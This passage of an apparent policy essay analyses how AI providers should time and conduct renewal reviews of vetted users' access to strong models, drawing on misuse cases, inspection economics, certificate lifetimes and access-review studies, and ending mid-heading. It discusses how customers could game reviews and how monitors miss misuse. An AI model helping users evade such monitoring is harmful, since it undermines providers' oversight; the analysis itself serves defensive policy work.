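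Some of the most difficult cases are in biology. Two researchers in Anthropic's report used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Their stated aims were largely medical. The company's biological classifiers are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, so by design they let most of this work through. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers meant harm. It concludes that nobody can reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that providers should offer the most capable biological models only through programmes for trusted users.

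If a year of a researcher's prompts is compatible with making either a painkiller or a poison, rereading them on the renewal date will not show which the researcher intended. This ambiguity is a good reason to vet people before they get access. At renewal, a reviewer could learn more by asking the laboratory what it published, who funded the work and which safety committee approved it.

A renewal review has the least evidence of harm that happens outside the provider's systems. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran other models on local computers. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the design work but did not affect the platform. Anthropic also says that it can no longer observe propaganda campaigns once they go live, and relies on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what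 happened.

Sometimes the user reveals what happened. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. If the rocket had worked, the group would have had less reason to mention it.

Misuse can also involve models from more than one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the people the company bans increasingly use several models, and the 2026 report of the same title adds that their activity is seldom limited to one platform. In a case from Google Threat Intelligence Group, criminals planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. Google concluded from the style of the exploit code, which included an invented severity score, that an AI model had helped to write it. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, so its own usage records would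 probably not have helped to detect the misuse.

### How providers found misuse, and how long it ran

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators found most of the propaganda operations in the company's September 2026 report through internal detection or continuing investigations. But a group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries tipped them off about one in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI did the same for one in Kenya.

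A renewal reviewer who looked only at the provider's own flags would miss such leads. Before renewing the testing firm's grant, the reviewer could ask whether other AI companies, security researchers or past clients had complained about the firm.

One biology case shows how much an investigation can reveal after a request is blocked. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. An automated system might have taken no further action, but Anthropic investigated because the research was due to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and evaded the company's regional restrictions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

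The report gives a duration for only some of the cases:

- Criminals used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
- The hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 organisations.
- A researcher planned experiments on bird flu over several weeks and thousands of messages, although Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to its weakest models.
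- A customer of the reseller account drafted a complete grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour.

All of these are short compared with a one-year term. If the three weeks of stolen use had fallen in the second month of the grant, an annual review would have come about ten months after the thief finished. The person under review would also have been the rightful owner, who would have had to explain attacks they knew nothing about.

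These cases cannot show how long misuse usually lasts. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or novel, and says they are not typical. They also include only misuse that was detected, so an operation that ran undetected for two years and then stopped would not be in the report. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none involved the Fable or Mythos models, so they are better evidence about ordinary accounts than about vetted users with access to the strongest systems.

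The closest thing in the report to a renewal review is a search of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states. Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. Anthropic had picked this group because it was worrying, so reviewers of vetted customers should expect an even higher share of innocent work.

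### What renewal adds to real-time monitoring

A real-time monitor can stop an attack while it is happening, which a renewal review almost never can. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, which is shorter than any sensible access term.

A renewal review can detect gradual changes in use. Suppose the firm's exploit work has moved over ten months from banking websites, its stated speciality, to industrial control systems. No single week looks unusual, but comparing the first month with the last would reveal the change. The provider normally deletes conversations within 30 days, so it would need to have kept other records for this comparison, such as monthly counts by subject.

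This advantage may shrink. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built already gathers weak evidence across many conversations as they happen, and *Magnet* recommends that providers monitor users over long periods. If such monitoring becomes good enough, it will detect the move to control systems in the autumn, months before the review the following June.

Collecting context is harder to automate. A real-time monitor has to allow or refuse a request within seconds, while a renewal reviewer can write to the firm and give it two weeks to find a contract. The reply may settle a question that further reading could not. A provider can also write when access has no end date, but it then has to find a reason to contact this particular firm, and the firm has less reason to answer promptly.

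A renewal also forces a decision. Suppose the monitor raised seven mild flags at the testing firm over the year, none serious enough to justify a suspension. Under an open-ended grant, the flags could go unreviewed indefinitely. At renewal, somebody has to look at all seven. If they came from one authorised test of a hospital, the reviewer can record that and clear them. If they all came from one tester, in weeks when the firm had assigned that tester no work, the reviewer has found a pattern that the monitor did not detect.

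Often the answer will be less clear. The client may have gone out of business, or the tester may have left and taken the notes. The reviewer then has to decide whether to renew access for a firm that is probably honest, since misuse is rare among vetted holders, but cannot prove it. Refusing every such firm would repeat the mistake of the 495 wrong flags. The reviewer could instead renew the grant for exploit work on the condition that the firm records a job number and the client's permission for each test, so that it can answer the same question at the next review.

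## How customers can game a review period

A holder that knows a review is coming can change what the reviewer will find. The testing firm might do this honestly, by recording a job number and the client's permission for every test. Another holder might behave well only when it expects to be checked. Research on inspections in other fields shows that people respond to when a check happens and what it measures, though often modestly. A provider could prevent much of this by reviewing the whole term, but it would need to keep records for that long.

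### Announced and secret checks

Inspectors who can't check everything have to decide whether to reveal what they will check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, treats this as a problem of catching speeding drivers. Suppose a road is 100 miles long and the police can watch five of those miles. Speeding is worth $3 a mile to a driver, and the fine is $100. If the police keep their positions secret, a driver who speeds has a 5 per cent chance of a fine on each mile. That is an expected cost of $5 a mile, so nobody speeds. If the fine is only $40, the expected cost falls to $2 a mile and everybody speeds along the whole road. The police would then do better to announce where they are, because drivers would slow down for those five miles.

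Lazear applies the same reasoning to school tests. For students who find learning hard, the school should announce exactly what the test will cover, because they may not study if it could cover anything.

If a reviewer checks five of the testing firm's 61 targets without revealing which five, a tester who attacked one unauthorised target has about an 8 per cent chance of being caught. If being caught would cost the tester $200,000 in lost earnings, the expected loss is about $16,000. That should deter someone offered $10,000 for the attack, but not someone offered $50,000. If the provider couldn't do more checks, it could announce that it will always check hospitals and power companies. This would leave other targets less well protected, but make a penalty nearly certain for the most dangerous attacks.

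All of this assumes that the person using the model cares whether the provider renews the firm's access, but a thief using the firm's account doesn't.

### Fixed dates, random dates and a mix

Unlike Lazear's drivers, who make a single choice, a holder makes choices throughout a term. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low at any moment. Effort makes high quality more likely, but it costs the firm money and nobody else can see it. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. A regulator pays for each inspection, which reveals the firm's current quality to the public, and looks for the best inspection schedule that keeps the firm at full effort throughout.

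If the inspection date is fixed, the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection, because the next one is a long way off and any quality it builds now may be lost by then. The regulator must therefore set the next date close enough to motivate the firm even on the first day, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary later on. Random inspections avoid this waste because the next one could always come tomorrow.

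In the model by Varas and colleagues, a firm's effort depends on T, the time until the next inspection. Let r be the rate at which the firm discounts future earnings and λ the rate at which quality can change. The firm makes full effort only if the expected value of e^(−(r+λ)T) is always at least q, a number that rises with the cost of effort. The longest fixed interval between inspections that meets this condition is ln(1/q) / (r + λ), and the lowest rate of random inspections that meets it is (r + λ)q / (1 − q).

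For example, if r + λ is 1 a year and q is 0.5, a fixed schedule needs an inspection about every eight months, or 1.44 a year. A random schedule provides the same minimum incentive with one inspection a year on average, about 30 per cent fewer.

Inspections can also give the regulator useful information. A regulator that knows which schools are good can help students choose between them, but a second inspection a day after the first would reveal almost nothing new. Fixed dates are best if the regulator mainly wants information and the firm needs little encouragement, while random dates are best if the regulator only wants to motivate the firm.

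When both purposes matter, the best schedule may be a mix. After each inspection, a firm gets a "holiday" from inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others into a pool for random inspection. With the numbers above and a three-month holiday, it would inspect 28 per cent of firms as soon as the holiday ended and the rest at an average rate of once a year.

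A renewal review has both purposes, but a provider with complete records can look back over a year, whereas an inspection in the model shows only the firm's quality on that day. The model also assumes that the regulator keeps to its schedule. A busy provider could skip random checks without anyone noticing, while a missed renewal date is obvious. Varas and colleagues suggest that a regulator with many firms could commit to inspecting a set fraction of them in each period.

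*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models a worker who loses the job if an inspection reveals shirking, which is similar to a customer being refused renewal. In this model, random inspections are best when the work mainly prevents breakdowns, and periodic inspections are best when it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. A provider worried about misuse is trying to prevent a breakdown, so this result favours reviews at unpredictable times.

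In the model in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), a firm can report its own breaches to a regulator. The regulator gets the most compliance by making inspections predictable and suspending them while the firm admits it is out of compliance. A provider that relies on a testing firm to report a rogue tester therefore has some reason to keep its reviews predictable.

### How people behave around inspections

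Hospitals are an example of organizations that can't prepare for an inspection but know when it has started. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, arrives without notice every 18 to 36 months and stays for a week, according to AcademyHealth. Losing accreditation can harm a hospital's reputation or even lead it to close.

Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes a 2017 study of these visits led by Harvard researchers. They compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks from 2008 to 2012 with similar patients admitted in the three weeks before or after. Of the first group, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the second. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.12 percentage points (plausible range 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions during inspection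 weeks. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points.

The improvement in the study did not seem to be related to the things inspectors check, such as infections, and the researchers suggest that staff were simply more vigilant while being watched. Reading stored prompts does not have this effect, because the tester has already done the work. But if a provider told the testing firm that its review had started and then read the next two weeks of sessions, it would see how the firm works when it knows it is being watched, as staff did during an inspection week.

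Air pollution monitoring provides a better test of what happens when the schedule of checks is known. US regulators check many places for airborne particles only once every six days, and they publish the calendar a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings for 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013 and found that pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days.

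Zou found no such gap at sites with daily monitoring. At sites where the monitor had been retired, the gap closed because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored, so polluters had apparently been cutting back on those days rather than moving their pollution to other days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual legal limit, and disappeared when it had been far below the limit.

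Regulators judge counties by these readings, so local governments have a reason to help keep them low. On monitored days, they were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. A testing firm's managers could similarly ask all staff to be careful in the month before a review. Zou's results suggest that a holder is most likely to do this when it already has several flags against it and fears a refusal.

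In both of these cases the inspector's attention changed. *The effect of employment protection on worker effort* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2005) covers a case in which only the penalty changed. It followed 858 new recruits at a large Italian bank for a year. The bank could dismiss them at will during their first 12 weeks, after which the law protected them strongly. *Absenteeism and employment protection* (2004), an earlier paper by the same pair, reports that absence for illness rose from 0.68 per cent of working time during probation to 1.50 per cent afterwards, which is equivalent to a rise from 1.6 to 3.6 days in a year of 240 working days.

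The recruits' absences jumped when probation ended. The bank recorded absences the same way all year, so the recruits were still being observed. If they had just been settling in or copying their colleagues, absences should have risen gradually.

A holder whose grant has just been renewed is in a similar position to those recruits, but has less protection because the provider can still revoke its access. The two positions are most alike if the provider rarely does so. Unlike the recruits, who go through probation only once, the holder would also face another review at the next renewal. Ichino and Riphahn point out that people can probably keep their absences down for three months more easily than for longer, which is a reason to judge a holder on more than a few weeks of good conduct.

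Banks can also make themselves look safer by reducing their debt on the day it is measured. They borrow through repos, short-term loans in which a bank sells securities and agrees to buy them back, often the next day. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, used confidential daily data to show that non-US banks withdrew about $170 billion, roughly 10 per cent of the total, from one US repo market before the end of each quarter and returned soon afterwards.

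US banks in the same market did not do this. They had to report their average position over the quarter as well as their position on the last day, while non-US banks reported only the last day. The two groups differ in other ways, but Munyan thinks the reporting rule is probably a main cause.

The practice has continued in Europe. Bassi, Behn and colleagues examined 36 large euro-area banks from 2016 to 2021 and found that the banks cut their repos by about 12.5 per cent before the end of a quarter and up to 25 per cent before the end of a year. Banks with less capital relative to their size cut more. The European Central Bank blog post *Closing the blinds on banks' window dressing* (2024) estimates that this behaviour let as many as 13 banks reduce their capital requirements between 2014 and 2020.

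Regulators have responded by measuring averages. Large EU banks must now report quarterly averages and daily amounts for these transactions. In 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed using averages for some measures of a bank's importance that it had previously taken on a single date each year. This remedy also works well for AI access, because a reviewer will learn more about the testing firm from monthly totals for the whole term than from the week before the application.

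### What an AI customer might do

None of this evidence comes from AI customers. A firm might game a review to hide misuse, but an honest firm might also do it out of fear of losing a tool it needs. The easiest way is to be more careful as the review approaches. If managers remind everyone of the rules in May and stop in July, a review in June will make the firm look more careful than it usually is.

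A holder may also use the model just to show that it still needs access. If reviewers treat an idle account as grounds for refusing renewal, every holder has a reason to keep its account busy. If the testing firm had given up exploit development, it could easily send a few hundred pointless requests, which would make a count of requests useless as evidence of need. A recent contract for exploit work is harder to fake. The provider could also promise to restore access quickly when a firm that had a quiet year wins a new contract, so that the firm would feel less pressure to look busy.

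Ordinary work can lower a customer's flag rate without reducing the number of flags. Twelve flags in 600 sessions is a rate of 2 per cent, but twelve in 6,000 is 0.2 per cent. The customer might have added the other 5,400 sessions to lower the rate, or its office staff might have started using the model to write emails. Either way, the reviewer should calculate the rate only for the work that needed the grant, and should look at each of the twelve flags.

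Schools have changed what a test measures in a similar way. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, compared punishments in 41,803 incidents that each led to the suspension of two students. Schools tended to punish the weaker student more harshly throughout the year, but the difference grew substantially around the time of state tests, and only in the grades that took them. Suspending weak students during the tests could raise a school's average score without anyone learning more.

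The testing firm could also improve its record by doing its most sensitive work with another company's model. The provider would then renew the grant based on the firm's safest jobs. But the firm might have innocent reasons to use another model, such as price or a client's demand for confidentiality. A reviewer could ask for a list of the year's jobs and check how many appear in the records. If the firm had 60 contracts and only 40 appear, the records cover two-thirds of its work, but this doesn't show that anything was wrong with the rest.

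Gaps in the records are more worrying when the customer keeps them. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents evidence that pollution monitors were shut down strategically. A provider that lets the customer store the records should therefore require an explanation for any missing weeks and not assume they resemble the others.

The threat of losing access does little to restrain a customer that already expects to lose it. If its managers know that they cannot explain a serious flag, someone at the firm may misuse the model while it is still available. Written warnings and extensions during a review are fair to honest customers, but they lengthen the time in which this can happen. The provider can limit the danger by moving the customer to a lower access tier when it sends a warning about serious misuse, and by monitoring it until access ends. The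 risk of prosecution or a lawsuit can also deter misuse, because it remains after access ends.

A holder that is refused can try again, and repeated attempts can defeat an imperfect review. Anthropic, for example, lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. If a dishonest holder has a 20 per cent chance of passing each time and each reviewer starts afresh, it has about a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The new reviewer should see the old file and ask what has changed.

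A customer who is refused renewal might reapply under another name. Anthropic's checks make this harder, because an individual must show a physical identity document and may have to take a live photograph, while an organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number. These details identify the applicant but may not link it to the customer who was refused. A provider could also compare the applicant's owners, officers and named testers with those of customers it has refused. It should treat a match as a reason to ask questions, since an honest tester may have left a firm that misused its access.

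### Whether the records cover the whole term

Complete records would defeat the tactics that depend on timing. If the reviewer can read all 12 months, good behaviour in June will not hide an unauthorised exploit from October. Unlike the counties in Zou's study, the customer would have no unmonitored days on which to relax. Complete records would not stop a customer from using other models or returning under another name.

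This holds only if the records are kept for the whole term. If the term is 12 months and unflagged content is kept for the usual 30 days, the reviewer would see unflagged content from only about 8 per cent of the year. The air monitors in Zou's study covered about 17 per cent of days, spread evenly over the year, but the reviewer's 8 per cent would all come from the month before the review, when the firm has most reason to be careful. If the renewal date never moved, the reviewer would see the same month every year.

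Providers keep flagged content for longer, but this doesn't help reviewers find harmful sessions that the monitor missed. Suppose a holder has 100 harmful sessions spread evenly over a year, and the provider's monitor flags 80 of them. By the time of the renewal review, the provider still has those 80 but has deleted about 18 of the 20 that the monitor missed. Reviewers could then find at most two harmful sessions that the provider did not already know about, or none if the holder had behaved well in the last month. With a full year of records, they could find up to 20.

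Keeping everything for a year would fix this, but it would put the firm's clients at greater risk. Details of how to break into a bank would stay on the provider's computers for 12 months instead of one, and a thief who got in could steal far more.

A provider could save a small random sample instead. If it kept 25 of the firm's sessions each month until the renewal, the reviewer would have 300 sessions from the whole year. The firm would not know which sessions the provider had chosen. With a sample that small, the reviewer would probably miss a handful of harmful sessions among thousands, but could see whether the firm behaved differently in October than in June. The firm's clients would have to accept that the provider might keep some of their data for a year.

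### Honest customers who play safe

A review can also discourage legitimate work. Justice Department officials suggested this may have happened with the FBI's searches. Ichino and Riphahn warn that some of the bank's recruits may have kept their absence rate low by going to work ill, which could have made them sicker or infected their colleagues.

Security testers face a similar temptation to avoid work that could be flagged. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block some permitted security work, so even a careful tester could collect flags. Suppose access is worth $200,000 a year to a testing firm, and each suspicious-looking job done with the model raises the chance that renewal is refused by half a percentage point. Using the model on such a job then has an expected cost of $1,000. If the model would save the firm only $600 on the job, the firm will do the work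 without it or run a less thorough test. The client may lose far more than $1,000 if the firm misses a flaw, but the client has no say in the decision.

The provider might mistake this caution for success. In the earlier example of 10,000 holders, the review flagged 80 misusers and 495 honest holders. If half of those honest holders had avoided anything that might look suspicious, the share of flags that were correct would have risen from 14 to about 24 per cent. The review would have seemed more accurate, even though it caught no more misuse and clients were getting worse tests.

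A provider can reduce this fear by publishing what counts as misuse and promising that a flag won't count against a firm that can produce the client's permission. Honest testers mainly need to know the rules, so the provider can still keep secret which sessions it will read. Knowing that would help a dishonest tester more than knowing the rules. The provider could also ask firms whether they have stopped using the model for any legitimate work, preferably in an anonymous survey, since few would admit it to the person deciding their renewal.

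### The provider's reasons to renew

Providers have their own reason to let a review go well, because they earn money from the holders they renew, while strangers bear much of the harm if a holder misuses the model. Suppose renewing a grant would bring the provider $100,000 in profit and the holder $50,000 in benefit, but carries a 2 per cent chance of misuse that would do $10 million of damage, an expected harm of $200,000. If the provider would bear only a tenth of that damage, its expected loss is $20,000. It can therefore expect to gain $80,000 by renewing, even though the expected result for everyone combined is a loss of $50,000.

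This can affect decisions even if nobody at the provider is corrupt. A reviewer may give a large customer three chances to find a missing contract and a small customer only one. The account manager may know the large customer's staff and vouch for them. If the review is expensive, the provider may also decide that a small firm isn't worth the trouble, so the incentive that makes it lenient with large customers could make it harsh with small ones.

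A provider has reasons to be strict, since a serious attack traced to one of its approved customers would damage its reputation and might bring lawsuits or new laws. But those harms are uncertain and may come years later, while the revenue lost by refusing a renewal appears in the next quarter's accounts.

This makes it harder to rely on the provider's promise to carry out random checks, which Varas and colleagues take for granted in their model. The provider could separate its reviewers from its sales staff and publish how many renewals it refuses, by customer size. A low refusal rate would prove little, since most vetted holders are probably honest. Outside auditors could learn more by taking a sample of renewed grants, removing the customers' names and revenue, and asking different reviewers to decide them again. If those reviewers refused large customers much more often than small ones,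 the provider would have evidence that money had influenced the original decisions.

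## How long a grant should last and when to review it

If a provider sets long terms, misuse may continue for months before anyone reviews it, but shorter terms mean paying for more reviews and interrupting honest customers more often. A simple formula can balance these drawbacks, although it needs estimates that providers do not appear to have published.

### A formula for the term

Suppose each review costs c dollars and a grant lasts T years, so reviewing each holder costs c/T dollars a year. Holders start misusing the model at a rate of r a year, and a holder who does so causes h dollars of harm a year until a review finds the misuse. Each review finds it with probability d.

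If misuse can begin at any time, it begins on average half a term before the next review. Each review that misses it lets it continue for another full term. Reviewers need 1/d attempts on average, so misuse lasts for half a term plus (1/d − 1) further terms, which comes to T(1/d − 1/2). The yearly cost per holder is therefore:

c/T + rhT(1/d − 1/2)

A longer term reduces the cost of reviews but increases the harm. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

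T = √(c / (rh(1/d − 1/2)))

The results below use invented figures: a review costs $2,000, 1 per cent of holders start misusing their access each year, and misuse does $1 million of harm a year.

| Chance that a review finds the misuse | Best term | Yearly cost per holder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.6 months | $6,300 |
| 50% | 4.4 months | $11,000 |
| 20% | 2.5 months | $19,000 |
| 5% | 1.2 months | $39,500 |

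If reviews are less likely to find misuse, the term should be shorter so that the reviewer has more chances to find it. But improving the reviews may be cheaper. If spending $4,000 on each review raised the chance of finding misuse from 20 to 50 per cent, the yearly cost would fall from about $19,000 to $15,500, and the best term would lengthen to about six months.

Because the formula takes a square root, errors in its inputs have a fairly small effect. A term twice or half as long as the best one raises the yearly cost by only 25 per cent. Rough estimates are therefore enough for a provider to choose between three months and two years, though not between seven months and eight.

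### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the misuse. This is reasonable if the reviewer reads a new random sample each time, but not if the fact that would reveal the misuse is in a contract the reviewer never asks for, because then every review will miss it.

Suppose a review would find a fifth of all misuse immediately and could never find the rest. The detection rate is still 20 per cent, but shorter terms now help only with the fifth that reviews can find. The best term becomes 17 months instead of 2.5. A provider therefore needs to know why its reviews miss misuse before it decides how often to hold reviews.

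The cost of a review should also include interruptions to honest holders. If each review has a 5 per cent chance of disrupting an honest firm's work, at a cost of $60,000, the expected cost of a review rises from $2,000 to $5,000. With perfect detection, this lengthens the best term from 7.6 months to a year.

Real-time monitoring also lengthens the best term, because the review has to find only the misuse that the monitor missed. If monitoring quickly stops 80 per cent of misuse, the best term with perfect detection at review rises from 7.6 months to 17. However, misuse that gets past a monitor is probably also harder for a reviewer to find, which shortens the best term again.

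The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily. A tester who breaks into a bank in one afternoon and then stops will have done the damage before the next review, whether that is a week or a year away. The prospect of a review might still deter the tester.

### Leases on computer files

Terms can be very short when renewal takes almost no effort. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) studied computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. Local copies save time, but they may be out of date if someone has changed the original. In the paper's scheme, the server gives each computer a lease for a set time. Until the lease ends, no one can change the file without that computer's approval, so the computer can reuse its copy without checking. If the computer crashes and can't approve a change, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change.

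A longer lease needs fewer renewals but means a longer wait after a crash. If a computer reads a file R times a second and its lease lasts t seconds, each renewal covers 1 + Rt reads, so renewal traffic falls to 1/(1 + Rt) of what it would be if the computer checked on every read. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on one system, so a 10-second lease cut this traffic to about 10 per cent. By the same formula, a 30-second lease would cut it to about 4 per cent, but this small further reduction would make the wait three times as long.

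Renewing a lease takes little work because the server only has to check whether the file has changed, using information it already stores. An AI provider could check a company register with almost as little work. If each review cost $20 and detection were perfect, the best term would be 23 days. But leases deal with computers that crash or lose contact, whereas a reviewer must also consider whether the grant holder is lying.

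### Website certificates

Website certificates are a closer comparison, because an outside organisation checks the holder. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real website and not an impostor's. Before issuing one, the organisation checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) will cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to the issuer DigiCert. The forum's members are certificate issuers and companies such as browser makers. None voted against the change, though five issuers abstained.

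The forum's reasons closely resemble the case for expiry by default. A certificate is accurate when issued but becomes less reliable as domains change hands. Issuers don't always revoke bad certificates promptly, and revocation works only if several parties act, but browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

The ballot also cuts how long an issuer can rely on an earlier check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. Without this change, an issuer could give out about eight 47-day certificates in a row based on a single check. Short grants of AI access would have the same problem if the provider kept renewing them based on the evidence in the original application.

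Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, estimated the benefit of shorter terms. They looked for valid certificates that let an outsider impersonate a site, such as a former owner of the domain who still held a working key. They calculated how many days of this improper access earlier expiry would have prevented.

| Maximum life of a certificate | Domain changed owner | Site left Cloudflare, which managed its certificate | Outsider obtained the key |
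|---|---|---|---|
| 215 days | 36% fewer days | 45% fewer | 44% fewer |
| 90 days | 87% fewer | 75% fewer | 75% fewer |
| 45 days | 97% fewer | 98% fewer | 90% fewer |

A shorter lifetime often cut improper access short rather than preventing it. Only about 1 per cent of the key compromises happened more than 90 days after issue, so a 90-day limit would have prevented almost none of them. Similarly, if a tester at the 40-person testing firm started attacking strangers in the first month of a grant, a three-month term would limit the damage but not prevent the first attacks.

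The estimates also leave out renewals. Ma and colleagues warn that automatic renewal can prolong improper access. Someone who renews a domain's certificate by hand will probably stop when they plan to sell the domain, but forgotten software may keep renewing it. A provider that automatically renewed access for any firm with a current company registration could prolong misuse in the same way.

Even renewals that take little effort can drive some people away. TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate issuer that abstained from the vote on shortening certificate lifetimes, thought the cut from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. It feared that sites unable to automate renewals might give up encrypted connections, according to a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. A testing firm tired of paperwork might likewise switch to a downloaded model that no provider can monitor.

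### Managers who approve almost everything

Many companies periodically ask managers whether each employee still needs their permissions on the company's computer systems. These access reviews resemble the proposed renewal review more than certificates do, because they require a person's judgement.

Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten experts what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations was unnecessary. The average estimate was 22.8 per cent. Managers remove far fewer. In a quarterly review at a large European organisation, reported in a dissertation by Groll (2025), 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, or about 84 each. They kept 93.9 per cent of the permissions, removed 1.2 per cent and left the rest undecided.

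If the experts' estimate was right for this organisation, its reviewers found only about one in twenty of the unnecessary permissions. The true rate may have been higher, since earlier quarterly reviews could already have removed many of them.

The dissertation explains why reviewers tend to approve permissions. Somebody has usually approved the permission before, so it looks legitimate. If a manager wrongly removes it, a colleague can't work and everyone notices, whereas wrongly keeping it usually has no visible effect.

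At a detection rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives a review interval of about five weeks. Reviewing that often would probably waste a lot of time, because the same managers would have the same reasons to approve the permissions again. The organisation should find out how to improve the reviews before making them more frequent.

Expiry by default might solve this, because a reviewer has to act to keep a permission. Baumer and colleagues tested a similar idea on 102 participants from a university, who reviewed 160 permissions in a fictional marketing department, half of them unnecessary. The software preselected "accept" for every permission in one group, "reject" in another, and nothing in the third.

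The "reject" group removed 77 permissions on average, compared with 66 in the "accept" group and 68 in the group with no selection. But its decisions were no more accurate. Of the permissions it kept, 22.9 per cent were unnecessary, compared with 21.0 per cent for the group with no selection, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody's real job was at stake, so managers at work may behave differently. Still, the experiment is a reason to expect that a default of refusal will lead reviewers to refuse more often without necessarily making their decisions more accurate.

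### Removing permissions nobody uses

Software can avoid some of these problems by checking which permissions people use. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that compares a user's permissions with the ones they used in the past 90 days. It suggests removing the user's role or replacing it with one that has fewer permissions. Customers can ask for some suggestions after 30 or 60 days, but these may be less accurate. Amazon's version also looks back 90 days and repeats its analysis every 24 hours, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*.

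The length of this observation period also involves a trade-off. Sanders and Yue explain in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* that excess permissions increase the danger from stolen accounts, insiders and accidents, while missing ones stop people from doing their jobs. A 90-day period would flag the unused permissions of an employee who has changed jobs, but also a permission that another employee needs once a year to produce an annual report. Google's tool tries to predict which unused permissions a person will need later, and the customer makes the final decision.

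These tools measure whether somebody uses a permission, not whether they use it properly. A thief who uses a stolen account every week makes its permissions look necessary. At the testing firm, they could find the accounts of former testers, but not a current tester who is attacking strangers.

The provider could pause a firm's access to exploit development after 90 days without use, and restore it within two days when the firm sends a new contract. A pause this short would cause an honest firm little trouble, so the provider could impose it without a full review.

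### Dates, random checks, events and monitoring

The formula assumes evenly spaced reviews, but a provider can also review use after certain events or at random. The analyst firm KuppingerCole describes workplace access reviews as either periodic or triggered by events.

The renewal decision is best made on a fixed date, because if it could come on any day, the firm could not make commitments to clients. The provider can still deter misuse by choosing at random which sessions and jobs to examine.

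Some changes should prompt a check before the renewal date. If the firm gets a new owner, the provider should repeat its identity checks. If the firm's exploit work moves from banking websites to power stations, the provider should ask the firm who hired it.

When a provider releases a new model, it could extend existing grants to cover a small upgrade without another review. But if the new model is much better at attacking power stations, the provider should make a new decision about each holder.

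Triggers that are too sensitive are expensive. Three unnecessary reviews a year at $2,000 each would cost almost as much as the entire scheme would with perfect detection. A review after an event should therefore examine only what has changed. It also shouldn't postpone the renewal date, or a firm could put off the full review by reporting a trivial change every year.

Continuous monitoring is faster than any of these reviews, so it should handle urgent problems. The renewal date can then be the deadline for settling any less urgent alerts.

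### Between renewal and refusal

A reviewer who can only renew or refuse will probably renew in doubtful cases, for much the same reasons as the managers in Groll's data. Options besides renewal and refusal let the reviewer deal with a moderate problem without putting the firm out of work.

Narrowing the scope is best when the problem affects only part of the grant. If the firm has good records of its malware analysis but poor records of its exploit work, the provider can renew access for the malware analysis only.

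A shorter term makes sense when the reviewer is unsure about the holder and expects to learn more soon. Under the formula, quadrupling the chance of misuse halves the best term, so a firm with several unexplained flags might get six months instead of a year. Shortening the term is pointless if the missing evidence will never arrive, for instance because the client has closed and nobody kept the contract.

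Conditions work well for problems the firm can fix. Anthropic says administrators can already see in its console which requirement an inactive workspace has failed to meet. A renewal decision could be equally specific about what the firm has to fix.

A grace period gives a firm time to finish its existing work after the provider refuses to renew its access. The provider might allow 30 days to complete jobs already under contract, but not to start new ones. It shouldn't offer a grace period to a firm that has deliberately misused the model.

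Reviewers may also be more willing to restrict access if they can easily undo a mistake. Okta's *Security access reviews*, a guide to its review software, explains that reviewers can restore access they removed while the review is still open. A provider could likewise let a firm that finds a missing contract within two weeks regain access without reapplying.

Reviewers may use these outcomes to avoid ever refusing anyone. A firm could keep its access for years through six-month renewals, much as Congress kept Section 702 in force through short extensions. To prevent this, the provider could allow only one provisional renewal per problem. If the firm hasn't resolved the problem by the end of that renewal, it would lose the part of the grant that the problem affects.

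### A grant for the testing firm

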